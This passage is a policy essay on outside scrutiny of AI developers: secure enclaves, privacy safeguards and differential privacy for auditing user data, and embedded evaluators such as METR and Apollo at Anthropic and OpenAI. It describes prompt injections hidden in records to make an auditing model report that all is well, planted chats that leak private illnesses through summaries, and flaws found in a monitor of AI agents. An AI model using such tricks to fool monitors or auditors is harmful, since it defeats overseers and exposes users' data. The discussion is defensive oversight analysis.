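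| 1,000 replies of 2,000 characters from a steered or fine-tuned model | 2 MB | 3 minutes |
| Activations from one layer for a million tokens | 33 GB | 33 days |
| Activations from 100 layers for a million tokens | 3.3 TB | 9 years |

An evaluator can study Apollo's main concern, test awareness, without taking the weights. It could run its questions with and without steering against test awareness, and leave with both sets of replies and a probe score for each. If the steered model behaves worse, the ordinary score was probably too favourable. Steering can also damage a model in unrelated ways, so the evaluator should repeat the test with a random change of the same strength. Gradient searches are possible too, because the search happens inside and only the successful prompts leave. The exit check should hold those prompts for review, since they would be useful to criminals.

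These proposals are poorly suited to open-ended research. Someone looking for an unknown fault reads some activations, notices something odd, writes a new analysis and starts again. *vLLM-Lens* supports probes and steering, but a researcher who wants a new kind of measurement has to edit its source code. In an enclave, the edit would change the software's hash, and both sides would have to approve it again. Writing and approving a test took 28 minutes in OpenMined's rehearsal with GPT-2. If each round took that long, 20 rounds would take more than nine hours. A developer could shorten this by approving a general set of building blocks in advance, but the more the evaluator can do with them, the harder it is to predict what the results will reveal.

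Some evidence isn't in the finished model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that tests of the final version won't be enough to detect scheming. It wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A probe score can't replace reading those records, which contain much of what developers most want to hide.

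*Auditor in a box* suggests running an open-source language model inside the enclave, where it would examine the developer's private material and report only what both sides had agreed to. This could work for narrow, repeated checks, such as whether a developer ran a required test before each release. It is less convincing for an investigation, because the evaluator couldn't read the documents behind a surprising answer, and the developer could word its documents to mislead the language model.

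Casper and colleagues propose instead that auditors work in a secure room at the developer's premises, with unrestricted access to the model and under confidentiality terms like those for staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear sites this way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Auditors on site can follow up an unexpected finding without asking for a new measurement, but no limit on data applies to what they remember when they leave.

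## Outside scrutiny of systems that hold users' data

An auditor in a developer's secure room may also see users' private information. A chatbot's logs contain people's medical questions, legal problems and passwords, and a social network's logs show what each person saw. These users never agreed to let an evaluator study them, and most don't know the evaluator exists.

### Questions that need real records

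The evaluator with 1,000 biology questions can measure how well a model answers them, but can't find out how many people ask the model about biology, how they phrase their requests, or whether they act on a wrong answer. Anthropic acknowledges that this is hard even for a developer, because people use language models so much and in so many ways.

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, each study summaries of about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep consequential work for themselves. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved handing such work to Claude. Test questions could not have shown how often users do this, which affects how much harm a wrong answer can do.

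Public collections of chats are a poor substitute for real Claude conversations because they contain more casual use. The three groups first tested their research questions on one such collection, WildChat. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations.

Studying a system from outside also raises the privacy problem. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) looked for bias in rankings collected from LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. This required inferring the gender and race of the people in the results, which created new sensitive data about them.

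### What data minimisation requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to use personal data without consent if it has another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest. It also gives researchers some freedom to reuse data that a company collected for another purpose. That freedom depends on safeguards, above all data minimisation, which means that personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose.

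Before sharing any data, the company has to work out what a study needs and remove the rest. The evaluator has to ask a question narrow enough for the company to do that. If the evaluator receives personal data, it also takes on its own legal duties, including deleting the data once it is no longer needed.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine. It needs the question, the reply and perhaps the patient's age and weight. It doesn't need names, email addresses or the rest of each user's history, so data minimisation would keep them out of the file. Least privilege would limit who can open it. But the data must also be "adequate", because a file without the patients' ages might expose people's medical questions without showing which doses were dangerous.

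Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, so most of these duties don't apply to the evaluator if a study releases only anonymous results. Data in which codes replace names are not anonymous if someone could reasonably link the codes back to people. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) applies three tests from draft European guidelines. The released data must contain no combination of attributes unique to one person, must not be linkable to information about that person elsewhere, and must not support a specific conclusion about an individual.

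### The Christchurch Call project

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. A New Zealand government report found that online content had helped to radicalise him. New Zealand and France then founded the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups. Its members' promises included examining whether algorithms lead people towards extremist content. In 2022 the coalition began a project with OpenMined to let outsiders study those algorithms, though RNZ (2022) pointed out that the biggest platforms were not involved.

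Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how the project worked at Dailymotion, a French video platform:

1. Dailymotion loaded its data onto a secure server. The data listed each video's title and tags, along with how strongly the algorithm had recommended it.
2. It gave the researchers mock data on which to write and test their code.
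3. The researchers proposed a question, whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation.
4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the code to run on the real data.
5. The researchers received the result and nothing else.

Researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The project also covered LinkedIn, whose dataset had about 70 million rows, according to OpenDP, a maker of privacy software. Each row recorded the top post in a user's feed in one session. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that LinkedIn spread content more evenly than Dailymotion, where 10% of the videos received 75% of the recommendations.

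These findings are useful, but they don't address the question that led to the project, whether algorithms steer people towards extremism. A row for the top post also can't show which posts the algorithm rejected, so a researcher would struggle to tell whether the algorithm favoured that post or had no better post to show.

### What the company could refuse

The UK government's case study *OpenMined* goes too far in concluding that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. According to the same page, only four outside researchers had used OpenMined's software, and it wasn't yet ready for pilots on private data without the project's help.

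Beers and Toner acknowledge that every deployment so far had also let the company approve or deny each research question. A company can therefore refuse a question even when it no longer has a good privacy objection, or approve one about suggestive videos and refuse one about terrorism. Beers and Toner suggest that laws could require companies to cooperate with important research, and cite a proposed US law under which the National Science Foundation would vet projects. A simpler first step would be to let researchers publish the questions a company refused.

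The approval step protects the company's data, but no similar step ensures that the researchers get complete data. If Dailymotion had left out its most embarrassing videos, the code would have run normally and given a result more favourable to the company. Beers and Toner mention checks for deleted logs and substituted models as possible future features. Because the company reads the code, it also learns what the researchers are looking for before they get an answer.

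### How totals can expose one person

Even a result with no names in it can reveal something about an individual. If a researcher learns that 41 of 100 users searched for help with debt, and that 40 of the 99 users other than Ana did, the researcher can work out that Ana did too.

Each total looks harmless, and a company that approves the two questions on different days may not notice the problem. Refusing to report on small groups doesn't help, because both groups are large. A single table can leak information in a similar way. In an example from Anthropic, a group of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", so the remaining conversation must be "high", even if the company has hidden that category for being too small.

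### Differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the results. Let D be a dataset that includes Ana's record and D′ the same dataset with that record changed or removed. A program M that produces results is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much Ana's record can change the probability of any result, and a smaller ε gives her more privacy. The number δ (delta) allows for a very small chance of exceeding that limit.

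One person can change a simple count by at most 1, so the program can add to the count a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution centred at zero with a scale of 1/ε. This method has a δ of zero, and the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε.

The table below assumes the worst case for Ana, in which a snooper knows exactly what the other 99 users did and starts with a 50% belief that she searched for help with debt. After seeing the noisy count, the snooper's belief can rise to at most e<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>).

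| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Highest possible belief about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 users | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1.4 users | 73.1% |
| 5 | 0.3 users | 99.3% |
| 25 | 0.06 users | Practically 100% |

Each additional question weakens the privacy guarantee, because the values of ε add up. If a company allows a total ε of 1 for a study and the researchers divide it equally among 50 questions, each answer gets an ε of 0.02 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 71 users. That hardly affects a count in the millions, but it makes a count of 40 useless. This is a serious problem for safety research, which often looks for rare events, such as an algorithm leading a few dozen users to extremist videos.

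LinkedIn required differentially private queries, and its own data managers set the privacy budget, which limits the total privacy loss across queries. A company that controls the budget can effectively refuse a question without saying so, by approving it but setting the budget so low that the answer is too noisy to use. An evaluator should agree on the budget with the company before the study begins and publish it with the results.

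The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether the noise protects a single row or all of a person's rows. Someone who opened LinkedIn 50 times could account for 50 rows. If the noise protects each row at an ε of 0.1, the guarantee for all 50 is only as strong as an ε of 5, which allows near certainty.

### When a model summarises the chats

Conversations are harder to reduce to counts than clicks are. In Anthropic's pilot, Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, software grouped similar answers, and Claude described each group. The system dropped groups that were too small, and staff reviewed the descriptions before releasing them. Nobody outside Anthropic saw a conversation, and the company excluded its business and API customers. It removed or redacted less than 5% of the groups in each study. Under its contracts, Anthropic could review the researchers'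 work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not block inconvenient findings.

These protections come with no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of the tool, using invented medical chats as targets. They planted extra chats containing hidden instructions, and the resulting summaries often revealed the illness in a target chat. A language model meant to check the summaries for privacy problems flagged none of the 163 leaks.

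Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because outsiders learn the dates of a study only afterwards and their planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that opening the tool to outside researchers gives more people the knowledge and motive to try. In their tests, the attack became much less effective as the dataset grew, but it still exposed a few targets among 100,000 chats. Anthropic's argument therefore holds for most users, but it may not hold for someone targeted by a determined attacker. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks examining the pilot's results without identifying anyone, but they had only the finished summaries, so they couldn't test planted chats.

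*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers a differentially private alternative, which adds noise when grouping chats and choosing keywords, before a model writes the summaries. Google has since used it to study requests for AI-generated images, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). Annamalai and colleagues found that, in practice, the method protected the targets much better than the checking model did, even at an ε of 25. However, an ε of 25 provides almost no guarantee in the worst case, and at 50 the attack sometimes worked again. The added noise also made the summaries miss more topics.

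### The auditor in a box

*Auditor in a box* proposes running an open-source language model in an enclave. Such a model could also read users' records. The two sides first sign a "plan" that fixes the input data, every instruction to the model, all code and the form of the output. Each side then checks the attestation, sends in its encrypted data and receives only the output the plan allows.

In the prototype's example, a user uploads her own chats and an AI company may ask what percentage are about work. The system reports only totals for groups of at least three. That minimum would not have protected Ana, since groups of 100 and 99 both meet it. A real plan should therefore add differential privacy or limit overlapping questions.

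The prototype runs in a real enclave, but it isn't ready to hold real secrets because anyone can sign in as both parties and see both sets of data, and no determined opponent has tried to break it.

### Monitoring for customers promised zero retention

Zero data retention makes misuse harder to detect, because the developer can check each request only as it arrives and may miss a dangerous question split into several harmless-looking ones. But a developer that keeps the logs could search them for anything, and the customer can't see whether a monitor is set to detect bioweapons or political opinions.

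*Auditor in a box* proposes a compromise:

1. The customer and the developer sign a plan that lists the permitted topics and the form of the output.
2. The enclave publishes a key for locking data and keeps the one that unlocks them.
3. The developer locks each conversation with the public key and stores only the locked version.
4. When the developer wants to check something, it sends the locked logs and its question to the enclave. The enclave rejects any question outside the plan and releases only the agreed output.

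*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a related paper, adds that any change of scope needs new signatures from both sides. The output can be as small as one bit (yes or no), which limits how much can leak, but one bit can still be sensitive if the question is about one person.

The proposal acknowledges that this is no longer zero retention, because the logs exist. It also provides no way to show that the locked copy is the only one. The developer's model has to read a conversation to answer it, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a service that does this inside an enclave. A developer could therefore save a readable copy before locking the official one. *Auditor in a box* suggests that an evaluator with access to the developer's systems should return regularly to look for such gaps. Customers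 would then rely on a person's inspection as well as encryption.

### Manipulated records

Whoever supplies the records could hide a prompt injection in them, such as an instruction telling the auditing model to report that everything is fine. Because the model is open-source, the supplier can test injections on an identical copy until one works.

One proposed defence is to choose the model at random from several candidates for each run. If a trick fools only one of five models, it has a 20% chance of working in one run and about a 1 in 240 million chance of working in all 12 monthly runs. But the cheat can practise on all five models, and the attack by Annamalai and colleagues worked to some extent on four model families, so variety may help less than this calculation suggests.

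The other defence is for each side to add a secret filter that looks for hidden instructions, since an opponent can't practise against a filter it has never seen. But the filter's owner could misuse it. For example, a developer's filter that gives a separate yes or no for every conversation could secretly mark the ones that mention a political party. The plan should limit each filter to reporting a total, or to stopping the whole run without identifying which conversation triggered the stop.

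Limiting the output to a narrow form, such as a single yes or no, is probably the best protection. A hidden instruction can make a free-text summary repeat someone's illness, but a yes-or-no answer can't contain the illness's name, although the instruction can still make that answer wrong.

### When the auditor is mistaken

An honest model also makes mistakes. Suppose a customer has 10,000 conversations a week, none of them dangerous, and the auditor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000. It will flag about ten a week, and the chance of a week with no flags is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 0.005%. If the plan allows only a yes or no answer to "Was anything dangerous?", the answer will be yes almost every week, and the developer will learn nothing from it. To keep false alarms to one week in 20, the auditor could wrongly flag only about 1 conversation in 195,000.

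*Auditor in a box* lets customers appeal false alarms, and the enclave handles these appeals too. The customer can correct an error in the data that set off the alarm, or propose a second question whose answer explains the alarm, for example by showing that a suspicious name belongs to one of its own products. A public log records failed appeals, so it will be visible if a customer keeps trying different edits until one works.

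The proposal assumes that whenever a flag is wrong, evidence exists to prove it. That is often true for a misspelled word or a product name. It is less likely to be true for a question about poisons from someone who might be a novelist, because only that person may know why they asked. One customer could manage ten appeals a week, but a developer with 1,000 such customers would face 10,000 a week.

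Appeals also don't catch dangerous conversations that the auditor misses, since nobody appeals when nothing is flagged. The two sides could estimate the miss rate by adding invented dangerous conversations to the logs. If the auditor caught all 300 of them, its miss rate for conversations of that kind would probably be below 1%. It could still do much worse on dangers that the testers hadn't thought of, and no person could read the locked logs to check.

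## METR's access inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work on their premises and read their records. The companies protected their secrets with contracts, company devices and supervision instead of cryptography.

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this access lets evaluators watch models develop during training, follow decisions about their release, speak directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to this access in a September essay. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised "employee-like access" too.

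### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR was the first to get employee-level access at the company. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

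METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says in its headline that the company won't be able to silence the evaluators. This claim holds for METR's conclusions, but Anthropic can still remove some of the evidence for them.

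METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information, can publish without approval and have the same right to dispute redactions. Reuters reported that SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards.

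The tiers are a sensible use of least privilege, since someone who reviews one chapter doesn't need access to everything. The publication rights make less sense. SecureBio sees less than METR, so it has less to leak, yet it is the one that needs permission to publish. A right to redact dangerous details would deal with any concern Anthropic might have that findings about biological weapons are unusually dangerous.

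### What METR may not see and what it may not publish

Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR. An earlier, shorter version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead gives nearly the same list as grounds for redacting METR's reports. Readers of a redacted report still get the judgement of an outsider who has seen the evidence, whereas no outsider has checked material that METR can't read.

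Both versions could be correct, since Anthropic may withhold these three kinds of information from METR and also redact anything that gets through. Six people who use internal systems and talk freely with colleagues will probably pick up some architectural details.

Anthropic says that it can't make all of its compute and training information public, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, and that it gives evaluators deep access instead.

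| Information | Can METR see it? | Can METR publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risks, incidents and safety practices | Yes | Yes, without approval |
| Compute and training information | Probably much of it | Unclear; Anthropic considers some of it too sensitive to make public |
| Customer data | No | No |
| Legally privileged information | No | No |
| Model architecture | No | Anthropic can redact certain details |

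The second row may matter most. Neither news report lists training or compute as grounds for redaction, but CNA introduces its list with "such as", so there may be other categories. If Anthropic can redact anything about training, the categories are broader than "narrowly defined" suggests.

### Two escorted researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried a much more restricted arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

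The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities* notes that the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

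A short summary is reasonable for a security test, because a detailed one could help somebody evade the monitor. Saying nothing about redactions is harder to justify, because a sentence such as "OpenAI removed details that affect our conclusions" would help readers judge how far to trust the summary and be almost no use to an attacker. Earlier in the year, METR had been able to state in its *Frontier Risk Report* that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

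Keeping the devices on site protects OpenAI's files if an evaluator loses a laptop or has weak security at home, but it doesn't protect anything the evaluator remembers. It can also expose the evaluator's work, since whoever manages a computer can usually see which files its user opens. Those files may reveal what an embedded evaluator suspects, even if it has no secret test questions to protect. A company that learns which incident the evaluator is investigating can prepare an explanation before being asked about it.

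Time was the tighter limit in another investigation that summer, when researchers from METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face intrusion. They initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Even with a contractual right to open every file, an evaluator who has only six days to read them has much less access in practice.

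### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can get access to source code, intermediate versions of models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements allow access to some of the material developers guard most closely, but each evaluator has a narrow task.

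METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader task. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

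Apollo Research has the most detailed public terms. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or would reveal intellectual property. It can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

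| | METR at Anthropic | Pilot at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Two people | Six people |
| Supervision | Company hardware and offices | Escorts; devices stay on site | Approved contacts |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages it | Some technical staff | OpenAI chooses the staff |
| Publication | No prior approval | Broad summary only | Two reports |
| Redactions | METR can dispute them publicly | Researchers can't disclose them independently | Apollo can explain their effect |

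The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. That seems right, because none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is one of the main reasons to put an evaluator inside a company. OpenAI says the agreements support its pledge under the White House accord to accept independent assessments. They may well satisfy that pledge, which requires less than Altman promised.

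OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce and OpenAI plan another assessment in early 2027, with more models and deeper access.

### Why developers fear leaks

The Straits Times reports that developers worry about evaluators' staff taking proprietary information to rivals. The worry is reasonable, because METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Even an honest evaluator could cause harm, because someone who has seen a training trick at one company may find it hard to ignore when a researcher at another describes a problem the trick would solve.

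METR has internal barriers that reduce this risk (METR, 2026), but a developer cannot easily check what METR's staff say to each other. The developer can use a contract to penalise a leak if it can prove where the leak came from, which is difficult when hundreds of employees know the same secret. Withholding the information from evaluators is therefore the safest choice for the developer. Whether withholding it is acceptable depends on which safety claims evaluators can then no longer check, and on whether the developer could offer something less revealing instead.

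### Customer data

Excluding customer data protects businesses that pay for confidentiality and people who never agreed to let METR read their conversations. But it also prevents METR from checking directly how often Anthropic's safeguards miss a dangerous request in ordinary use.

Anthropic can give METR a ratio in place of some of the data. Suppose a filter flags 200 out of a million conversations and Anthropic's staff confirm that 150 of those are dangerous. The company can tell METR that 75% of the flags were correct without showing it any conversations. But this figure leaves out any dangerous conversations among the 999,800 that the filter let through, so somebody has to read a random sample of those. METR could choose the sample by number, have Anthropic's staff read it, and add some invented dangerous conversations to test whether the readers notice them.

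A sworn statement would be a poor substitute, because it can't cover problems the company has overlooked. Still, METR loses fairly little from this exclusion if Anthropic lets it study customer data in other ways, such as through the conversation summaries METR has already worked with.

### Legally privileged information

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. If a company shows them to an outsider, a court may decide they are no longer privileged. Anthropic therefore has a good reason for this exclusion even if it trusts METR completely.

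The exclusion makes it harder to check claims about what the company knew and when. Companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a serious incident, and the resulting report may be privileged. The facts usually aren't privileged, so METR can still ask for the computer logs and the engineers' messages and interview the people involved.

A senior officer could swear that no fact relevant to a safety finding appears only in privileged documents. The company could also give METR a list of the documents it withheld, with dates, authors and general subjects, as parties to American lawsuits commonly do. The share of incident files that are privileged can't replace a legal memo, but a sudden rise can be a warning. If the share went from 5% in one quarter to 60% in the next, METR should ask why.

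### Model architecture

A competitor could use a model's architecture directly, and a person could remember its main points without copying a file. But Reuters' source, who knew of past dealings between evaluators and developers, said that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes and redactions.

One example is the claim that a developer can catch a scheming model by reading its chain of thought. This monitoring works best if the model has to write down any long piece of reasoning. A different architecture might let it reason at length in internal numbers, which researchers call "neuralese". An evaluator who can't see the architecture has to rely on the developer to say whether the model can do this.

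A model of the usual design passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row before it writes something. Suppose the limit is 80. If a new model runs the same layers ten times before it writes each token, the limit rises to 800. The developer could report the ratio of 10 without revealing either number. METR would then know that the written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to the model's reasoning, although a rival who saw the ratio could also guess that the new model used some kind of loop.

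If the design hasn't changed, a sworn statement that the model has no loop that lets it reason at length without writing would be enough for many purposes. The company and many of its engineers know whether this is true, so a lie would be risky. But METR can't request a statement about a feature it has never heard of. Anthropic could let one METR researcher see the architecture and draft the questions, on condition that this person doesn't work on other developers' models for an agreed period.

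The exclusion may also affect access to training code, since the code that trains a model normally describes its architecture. METR argued in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Access to training code matters for claims such as Apollo's that training did not reward subversion. A sworn statement to that effect would be nearly worthless, because a developer can reward bad behaviour by accident and sincerely believe that it didn't.

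### A ratio in place of redacted evidence

METR's November study examined how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, using data on training, compute and unreleased models, as well as interviews with staff. Anthropic says the study was separate from the embedded access and began before it.

METR found that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company had published a figure of 1.7 with an earlier model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, which an evaluator without inside access could not have included.

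The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also said it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A developer could support such a claim by giving the ratio of one year's compute growth to the previous year's. If its largest model used 100 units of compute in one year, 400 in the next and 1,600 in the year after, compute grew fourfold both times. The ratio is 4/4 = 1, so growth did not speed up. A company that went from 3 units to 6 and then 12 would also have a ratio of 1, so nobody could work out the amounts from the ratio alone.

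But readers can't check a ratio without the numbers behind it, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had seen no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times and that it wasn't confident in this conclusion. Other experts should be able to examine a finding this uncertain.

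Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The argument is serious because METR's report is about the danger of AI progress becoming too fast. But it only applies to publishing the evidence, which Anthropic could still show to another evaluator in confidence.

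METR (2025) did this kind of checking itself when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage, and judged the company's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Another organisation could do the same for METR's November report by reading the full version and publishing only whether it agrees with the conclusions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs employees who are willing to talk. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

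Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR in that investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was how he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. All three researchers feared that the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from working with outsiders.

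OpenAI said the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called their conduct a "significant breach of trust". It denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The company told its staff it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which included keeping its promise to embed outside evaluators.

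Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The company may have legal reasons for that, and an employee with a good record on safety can still mishandle information. But whichever account is true, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious, because those who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A written policy would also help the company show which rule an employee had broken.

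The November agreements include restrictive rules on contact with employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about a manager is unlikely to accept that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Von Arx objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

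Apollo can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI provides a "formal attestation", meaning a statement from the company, not a report from a chip. The rule can prevent Apollo from publishing a rumour or a misunderstanding. It also gives OpenAI some control over what employees reveal, although Apollo can say when the company has declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

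METR proposed its own terms on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. Reuters reported that the terms include private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help most with the problem at OpenAI, provided the company also promised not to ask what anyone had said. The summer pilot shows why timely publication matters, because its public summary appeared 72 days after the work ended and described a monitoring system that OpenAI had already been expanding during the test.

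### Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

METR's donations come from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR doesn't depend on developers' money, but an evaluator whose work depends on access has a reason not to annoy the company that grants it.

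Accenture's position is more awkward. Its AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a damning report on Claude could hurt that market.

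Anthropic's criteria are that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too big to depend on Anthropic financially, but it uses Claude Code on this scale and may well depend on Anthropic operationally. Anthropic acknowledges the funding problem and says pooled or government money would be better, but neither source exists yet. Until one does, Anthropic could pay in advance for a fixed term, so that Accenture wouldn't lose the rest of its fee over an unfavourable report.

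Goodfire has a different conflict. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the work it will do for OpenAI's researchers looks more like consulting than an audit.

In all these cases the developer chose its evaluators. Experts told Reuters that this is a concern in itself, and some critics compare it with conflicts of interest in accounting. A developer could pick the evaluator that seems least likely to cause trouble, with no need for bribery. METR's record makes it an unlikely choice for that purpose, but nothing in the arrangement would stop another developer from choosing an evaluator for that reason.

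### The comparison with bank examiners

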